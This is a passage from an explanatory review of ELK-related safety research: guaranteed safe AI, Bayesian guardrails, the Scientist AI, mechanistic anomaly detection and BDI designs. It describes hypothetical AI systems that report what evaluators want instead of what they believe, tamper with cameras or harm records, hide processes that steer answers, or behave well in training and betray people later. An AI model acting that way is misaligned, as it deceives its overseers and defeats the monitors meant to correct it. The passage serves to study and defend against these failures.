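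There are more than 10^150,000,000 inputs of that size, far more than the hospital system's 10^5,000 prompts, so a huge number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof. Ordinary software is easier to verify because programmers build it from functions and loops that each have a purpose. A single argument can cover a loop however many times it repeats. A trained network doesn't come divided into parts like these, so researchers have to discover whatever structure it has.

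AI systems may be able to help with that too. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal worked on both the compact proofs and the software project. A model that can write millions of lines of proof could also try many more explanations of a network than people can, which could make proofs possible for networks larger than those that pick the biggest of four numbers. But ARC objects that large networks may have no short proofs, and in that case more searching would not help.

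Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't supply the formula for *b*. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a software verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier, the main difficulty becomes writing the specification and choosing the model and assumptions. For the libraries, engineers could write down what it means for a program to exit normally, but nobody can yet write down what it means for the hospital system to believe something. A proof that used a probe in place of that definition would be only as reliable as the probe.

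## Designs meant to make belief extraction unnecessary

Nobody can yet write down a formula for what a network believes, so some researchers are looking for designs that would be safe without one. Developers could check a system's actions against a separate model of the world, or try to train a system whose answers are its beliefs. They could also watch for good results produced in an unusual way, or leave important decisions to a program with a readable list of beliefs. Each design removes part of the problem but tends to leave a question like the one about the diamond in the vault in another part of the design.

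### A world model that people can inspect

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that add three parts to an AI system. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* must produce a guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The guarantee could be a proof for every input, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

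Suppose the hospital's specification requires the concentration of a drug in the blood to stay below 10 milligrams per litre. In a simple world model, the concentration is the dose divided by a volume that varies between patients from 30 to 50 litres. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to err on the side of caution where possible, so the verifier assumes 30 litres. A dose of 240 milligrams passes because the concentration can't exceed 8, and a dose of 360 milligrams fails because it could reach 12. Neither result depends on what the network that proposed the doses believed about them.

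The world model's predictions take the place of the system's beliefs. Dennis and colleagues did the reverse with their robots, putting a belief operator into the rule to avoid modelling the surroundings. That was a good choice for programs with readable beliefs, but for a neural network, modelling the surroundings may be easier than reading its beliefs.

But the world model has to include every effect that matters to the specification. If a second drug doubles the concentration and the model leaves this out, the verifier will still approve 240 milligrams, and some patients will end up with 16 milligrams per litre. Pharmacologists can probably write a good model of one drug, but nobody can write one that covers everything a general-purpose AI system might do in a hospital, so developers would have to learn much of it from data. If the learned model is another neural network, somebody has to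 find the part of it that represents the patient's heart, which is the ontology identification problem again, in the world model instead of the system. Developers could insist on a model that people can read, but it might predict less well.

The specification is also difficult to write, because a rule against harming people needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to define in general. They suggest writing definitions for particular settings, or using several specifications at once, some of them learned.

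Much of their case is that testing alone is worse. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This comparison is less encouraging for a system that gives people advice than for things engineers understand as well as steel, because no comparable theory predicts what people will do with the advice.

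### Listening to the most worried plausible theory

Developers who doubt their world model could use many models at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop this idea as a form of guaranteed safe AI, though they say it is an open question whether that programme can succeed. Their system considers many theories of the world and weights each by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the theory's initial plausibility by how well it predicted the data. Under each theory, a proposed action has some probability of causing harm. A *guardrail* blocks the action if the estimated risk is too high.

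Averaging the theories' estimates could be dangerous, because the correct theory may be in the minority. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by weight and keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and the theories above it. Here is an example with three theories about a dose:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Share of the weight so far |
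|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 60/60 = 100% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% | 30/90 = 33% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 10/100 = 10% |

If α is 20%, the guardrail keeps A and B and puts the risk at 0.5%, so it permits the dose under a 1% limit. If α is 5%, the guardrail also keeps C, puts the risk at 20% and blocks the dose.

They prove that if α is less than δ times the correct theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the correct theory, and so never underestimates the risk. But if the correct theory began with a weight of one in a million and the developers want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.000005%, and the guardrail would have to account for a huge number of far-fetched theories.

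Bengio and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simulation of a slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out too much. A very small α led to few explosions, but only because the guardrail rejected almost every action. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

The theories' weights are beliefs that anyone could read, at least if developers can calculate them. But the data about harm are only records. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when someone *records* that harm occurred. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same data, so more data won't change their relative weights. If somebody tampers with a record, the evidence favours the theory about records. These two theories are the direct translator and the evaluation simulator in another form.

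Bengio and colleagues reply that with a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the records first fail. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt without anyone knowing which theory is right. But the theory has to predict the tampering, and if one attempt succeeds, the false record counts as evidence against the correct theory.

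### Facts and reported claims in the Scientist AI

The *Scientist AI* is a more ambitious design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to train a network, the *Predictor*, that estimates the probability of any statement in ordinary language. For a statement *y* in a context *x*, its answer should approximate

P(*y* | *x*, training data)

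This is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give *y* after starting from some initial probabilities and taking all the data into account. The ideal reasoner has no separate step where it decides what to report, so if the training works, the Predictor's stated probabilities are its beliefs and nobody has to extract them. These probabilities can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call them honest because they depend only on the evidence and the initial assumptions, not on what effect the answer will have.

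A language model learns from text that mixes facts with mistakes, lies and fiction. The Scientist AI needs a labelling step, called *contextualization*, to separate the facts from the rest before training. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a report that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, rather than state the claim itself as a fact.

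The Predictor still has to form a view about the claim itself. Another model, the *Explainer*, suggests unobserved statements that could account for a record, and one of them must always be that the reported claim is true. Suppose a nurse has written that a patient is allergic to penicillin. If 5% of patients have this allergy, and nurses write such a note for 90% of those patients and 2% of the others, the probability that this patient is allergic is

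(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70

A doctor who asks whether the patient is allergic should therefore get an answer of 70%, while one who asks whether a nurse reported an allergy should get 100%. In effect, under this design, a question about a fact should get the translator's answer, and a question about what someone would say should get the simulator's.

Much depends on the labelling, which Bengio and colleagues specify "solely at the level of requirements", without a complete algorithm for producing the labels. Treating doubtful items as reports is a sensible default, but it doesn't help much with the vault, where the misleading evidence comes from a camera instead of a person. The cautious label would be "camera 3 recorded this image", which leaves the Predictor to infer the diamond's location. The Predictor then has to learn that "the diamond is on the pedestal" is about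 the diamond, not about what a careful observer would conclude.

Bengio and colleagues accept that skill with language doesn't guarantee that the Predictor will interpret a statement correctly. They argue that one fact can explain many measurements, reports, paraphrases and translations at once, so a Predictor that misinterpreted the statement would explain the data less efficiently. This is plausible for ordinary facts, but less convincing where careful observers are always right in the data and would go wrong only in new cases. Bengio and colleagues treat the argument as an assumption for developers to test, for instance with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or a report.

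### Training that ignores the consequences of answers

Even a system that only makes predictions could learn to influence the world. If the hospital's Predictor predicts that a patient will certainly die, the doctors may stop treatment and make the prediction come true. Developers who compared several versions of the Predictor by their accuracy in use might then choose the one whose predictions of death came true because doctors acted on them.

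Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of feedback. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and training may not reward or select a version of it because of what its answers would cause. It may still learn to forecast the effects of answers, including its own. Developers who later observe those effects can add them to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. The rule excludes forms of reinforcement learning that reward a system for bringing about particular results.

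They also give a mathematical version of this requirement. Roughly, if two possible futures are equally likely at the start, swapping them must not change how training treats a Predictor. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts affect which way it goes. A fully symmetrical Predictor can't steer the number to +10 from every starting point, because any push towards +10 must come with an equal push towards −10. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The condition therefore rules out many hidden aims but not all, and Bengio and colleagues say it's hard to test from a system's behaviour.

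### The guardrail and the safety bound

The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, the odds would roughly triple and the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it. This rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is often false in a hospital, and Bengio and colleagues note that such cases need a separate analysis.

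The hospital could also let an ordinary AI system suggest doses and have the Predictor estimate the risk of each one. The hospital would then be enforcing a belief-based rule using the Predictor's beliefs instead of the other system's. Nobody would need to know what the other system believed, but the Predictor's stated beliefs would have to be its real ones.

Training could go wrong and produce a Predictor that conceals danger. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as *dangerous* if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They prove that

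P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they sort randomly initialised Predictors, before any training, into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share within a band. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

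The proof takes only a few lines, so the important question is whether *C* and *R* are really small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

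Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the figure could be far larger. A Predictor that had never learned to recognise gradual manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues would treat a single missing concept as a question about how large *R* is, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that *R* is small for any specific danger.

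Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because training never receives a signal about which Predictors are dangerous, so it could favour the dangerous ones only by accident. This is a good reason to avoid rewarding consequences, but it doesn't measure *C*. They say that developers can't directly calculate either *C* or *R* in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors would disprove the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

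The bound also measures danger by the ideal reasoner's probabilities, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign that two drugs interact badly, a Predictor that approves the combination doesn't count as dangerous. The full argument depends on the ideal reasoner being safe behind the guardrail. Developers would have to check this separately, because tiny risks from many answers might add up to a large one.

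### Whether the Scientist AI avoids the ELK problem

Bengio and colleagues raise the ELK objection that a network's answers might not match its beliefs. They reply that the Scientist AI has to express much of its reasoning in statements that people can read. The Explainer proposes the statements, and the Predictor gives each one a probability that feeds into the final answer. A false rationale that only sounded good should be inconsistent with the other probabilities, and training would penalise it.

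They concede that this doesn't fully solve ELK. The network could still have beliefs that it can't put into words, or contain a hidden process that steers its most important answers. But they argue that such a process would either appear in the written explanations or need a long series of coordinated errors, which they expect to be very rare. They conclude that their safety argument doesn't require a complete solution to ELK. This is fair if the bound is as small as they hope, but it also means that the safety case depends most on the bound when the written explanations fail.

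Friedl and colleagues, however, write that their results "likewise apply" to systems like the Scientist AI. The two papers share an author, Francis Rhys Ward, and they don't strictly contradict each other, because their assumptions about training differ. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers training methods that, as far as the developers know, could produce any capable system. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective with exactly one perfect solution, which gives the Bayesian answer to every question, including questions about things nobody observed. A method that met this requirement and reached that solution would rule out the evaluation simulator wherever the simulator's answers differed from the Bayesian ones.

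Such a method is hard to build because nobody can calculate the Bayesian answer to a hard question and mark the Predictor's answer against it. Training has to rely instead on the records, on consistency between answers and on a preference for simple explanations. Consistency alone is not enough, as the experiments with contrast-consistent search showed. The Scientist AI is therefore best understood as a proposal for making training favour honesty, which is one of the options the impossibility theorem leaves open. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think it would work, but they leave the experiments to future research.

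### Flagging results that come about for an unusual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022, suggests a way to protect the diamond without extracting the predictor's beliefs about it. Developers collect cases where the diamond stayed in the vault and the cameras showed it. They then look inside the predictor for an explanation of why the cameras keep showing a diamond. Whenever the predictor predicts that the cameras will show a diamond in a new case, the developers check whether that explanation still applies.

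The usual explanation for the image might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same because somebody designed the new arrangement to look like the old one. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly, because the usual explanation doesn't include a sudden replacement. The explanation takes the place of the belief "the diamond is still there", so developers don't need to know how the predictor represents diamonds.

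A real explanation would combine many reasons, and the developers might not know which of them are bad. ARC proposes choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of training cases that could involve tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases might then be the complete set of good reasons. A new case is suspicious if even one of these sets fails to explain it. With ε at 0.5%, an example could look like this:

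| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Suspicious in a new case? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | no |
| The lock holds | 9.5% | no |
| An alarm scares off the thief | 0.4% | yes |
| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.1% | yes |

The method catches the tampering, but it also flags the alarm, which worked correctly. Such false positives are manageable if good defences like the alarm are common enough in the training data. A good defence that is missing from the training data is a bigger problem. ARC points out that if nobody tried to rob the vault during training, the method might treat a clever new defence exactly like tampering.

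A former ARC researcher has described an extreme case in which a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, and the AI system builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond drops back into place. It's hard to say whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. A definition of "the usual reason" loose enough to include this case might also include some kinds of tampering. The former researcher expects false alarms even when a robber uses a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expect them only in much stranger cases. Neither side can show it is right, because nobody has a working algorithm. To separate harmless surprises from harmful ones, the developers want to know whether the diamond is really there, which is the question they had hoped to avoid.

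ARC's first reply uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence works, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason, that the diamond is safe. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to interfere with each one, and the normal readings then have no such shared cause. The method would find the earliest point where the explanations of the two readings meet and check whether it is the same point as in training. A clever defence would pass this check. ARC thought the method plausible for simple kinds of explanation but mostly set it aside until it had a better definition of "explanation".

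ARC researchers have also considered a test based on what happens when a plan is only half finished. If an honest system carries out half of its plan to defend the vault, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it's gone. If a dishonest system carries out half of its plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Developers could use the predictor to check what the cameras would show with various parts of the plan deleted, and treat any disagreement between them as a sign of tampering.

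This idea doesn't obviously need a new theory, unlike the explanations. But a plan with 30 steps has more than a billion possible subsets, so developers would need an efficient way to search them. A system could also hire people to do the tampering, and carrying out half of that plan might mean that nobody gets hired. The test can also wrongly flag an honest system. If a thief is trying to tamper with every camera and the system is protecting them, deleting half of its actions leaves half of the cameras unprotected, and the cameras will disagree. ARC has no solution to this last problem.

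ARC also hoped to catch systems that behave well in training but plan to betray people later. During training, such a system's answers vary because its beliefs about the questions vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. When it betrays people, its answers depend on strategy instead, and the detector might pick up the change. A sceptic could reply that the system was serving its long-term aims all along, so its reason never changed. To distinguish the two cases, the detector would have to model the system's reasons at the right level of detail.

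### Tests of simple anomaly detectors

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested much simpler detectors on models like those of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic mistakes for "Bob". They suspected that a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. To prevent this, they used 16 names that signalled correct answers and 16 that signalled mistakes. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then tested them on hard questions with the 12 remaining names of each kind.

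Most of the detectors measured how far a model's activations were from those seen in training. The change of names usually made their task harder, so at least some earlier success with this kind of model may have come from recognising the name. These are the average scores on four of the tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the detector always ranked a case with a "mistake" name as more unusual:

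| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". However, on several other tasks where the detectors failed, Llama hadn't properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, but in the population task the answer was "true" for nearly all the easy questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones, which may have interfered with the detectors.

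These experiments are weak evidence about whether ARC's full idea could work, since none of the detectors contained an explanation of the model's behaviour. They show that unusual activations are a poor substitute for such an explanation, because activations can look normal when the model makes a systematic mistake and can look unusual just because a question is hard.

ARC's researchers have turned, for now, to the more basic question of why trained models perform well. In the personal overview from 2026, one of them lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher doesn't know of anyone at ARC who can explain how it would work, though many colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

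### Decisions that run through explicit beliefs

A more conservative design would follow the BDI programs used in robotics and have a program with readable beliefs make all the important decisions. In Luckcuck and colleagues' design for their nuclear waste rover, all information goes to a *central executive*, which contains a BDI agent and a component that explains the agent's choices.

Suppose the rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when its sensors detect an obstacle. Software turns the sensor data into a stored belief that the obstacle is there, and this belief triggers a different plan that sends the rover to waypoint C. If the operator asks why, the explainer can look up both the belief and the plan it triggered. An inspector can also ask in advance why the rover can't go to a spot beside a storage drum. The agent then tries out the instruction without moving, and the explainer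 reports which rule blocked it.

This makes belief extraction unnecessary for the agent's decisions, because the stored belief is the one the agent acts on. But the stored beliefs can still be wrong, as they could for the rescue robot. Suppose a neural network wrongly classifies the path as clear in 1 of every 1,000 readings of an obstacle, and the rover needs 200 such readings on a patrol. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "clear" is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The rover could hit a drum on nearly one patrol in five without breaking the rule against driving towards an obstacle it believes is there.

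Developers can deal with this kind of error by ordinary testing, since they can measure where the obstacles are, or by adding another sensor. Errors are much harder to deal with when a network supplies a broader belief. Suppose the hospital uses a BDI agent that approves a dose only if its list of beliefs contains "this dose is safe", and a large language model decides when to add that entry. A model checker could quickly prove that the agent follows its rule, but the language model is what judges whether the dose is safe. It might represent the dose as dangerous and still report that it is safe, because its training rewarded answers that evaluators liked. The agent's list would then contain the simulator's answer, and an inspector would still need a belief reader to find out what the language model believed.

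Luckcuck and colleagues would restrict neural networks to narrower jobs than this. That is probably the safest way to use the design, because people can check narrow beliefs such as "there is an object within one metre" or "the lab report gives a potassium level of 5.1". But programmers then have to foresee the situations and write plans for them. Hospitals would want a general-purpose model largely because it can handle cases that nobody planned for.

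The rover's designers suggest that their architecture should also work for systems that learn new plans, as long as the agent and the explainer can both read them. Readable plans would help an inspector, but if a new plan begins "when the patient is stable", some component still has to decide when that is true, and in a hospital that component may well be a neural network.
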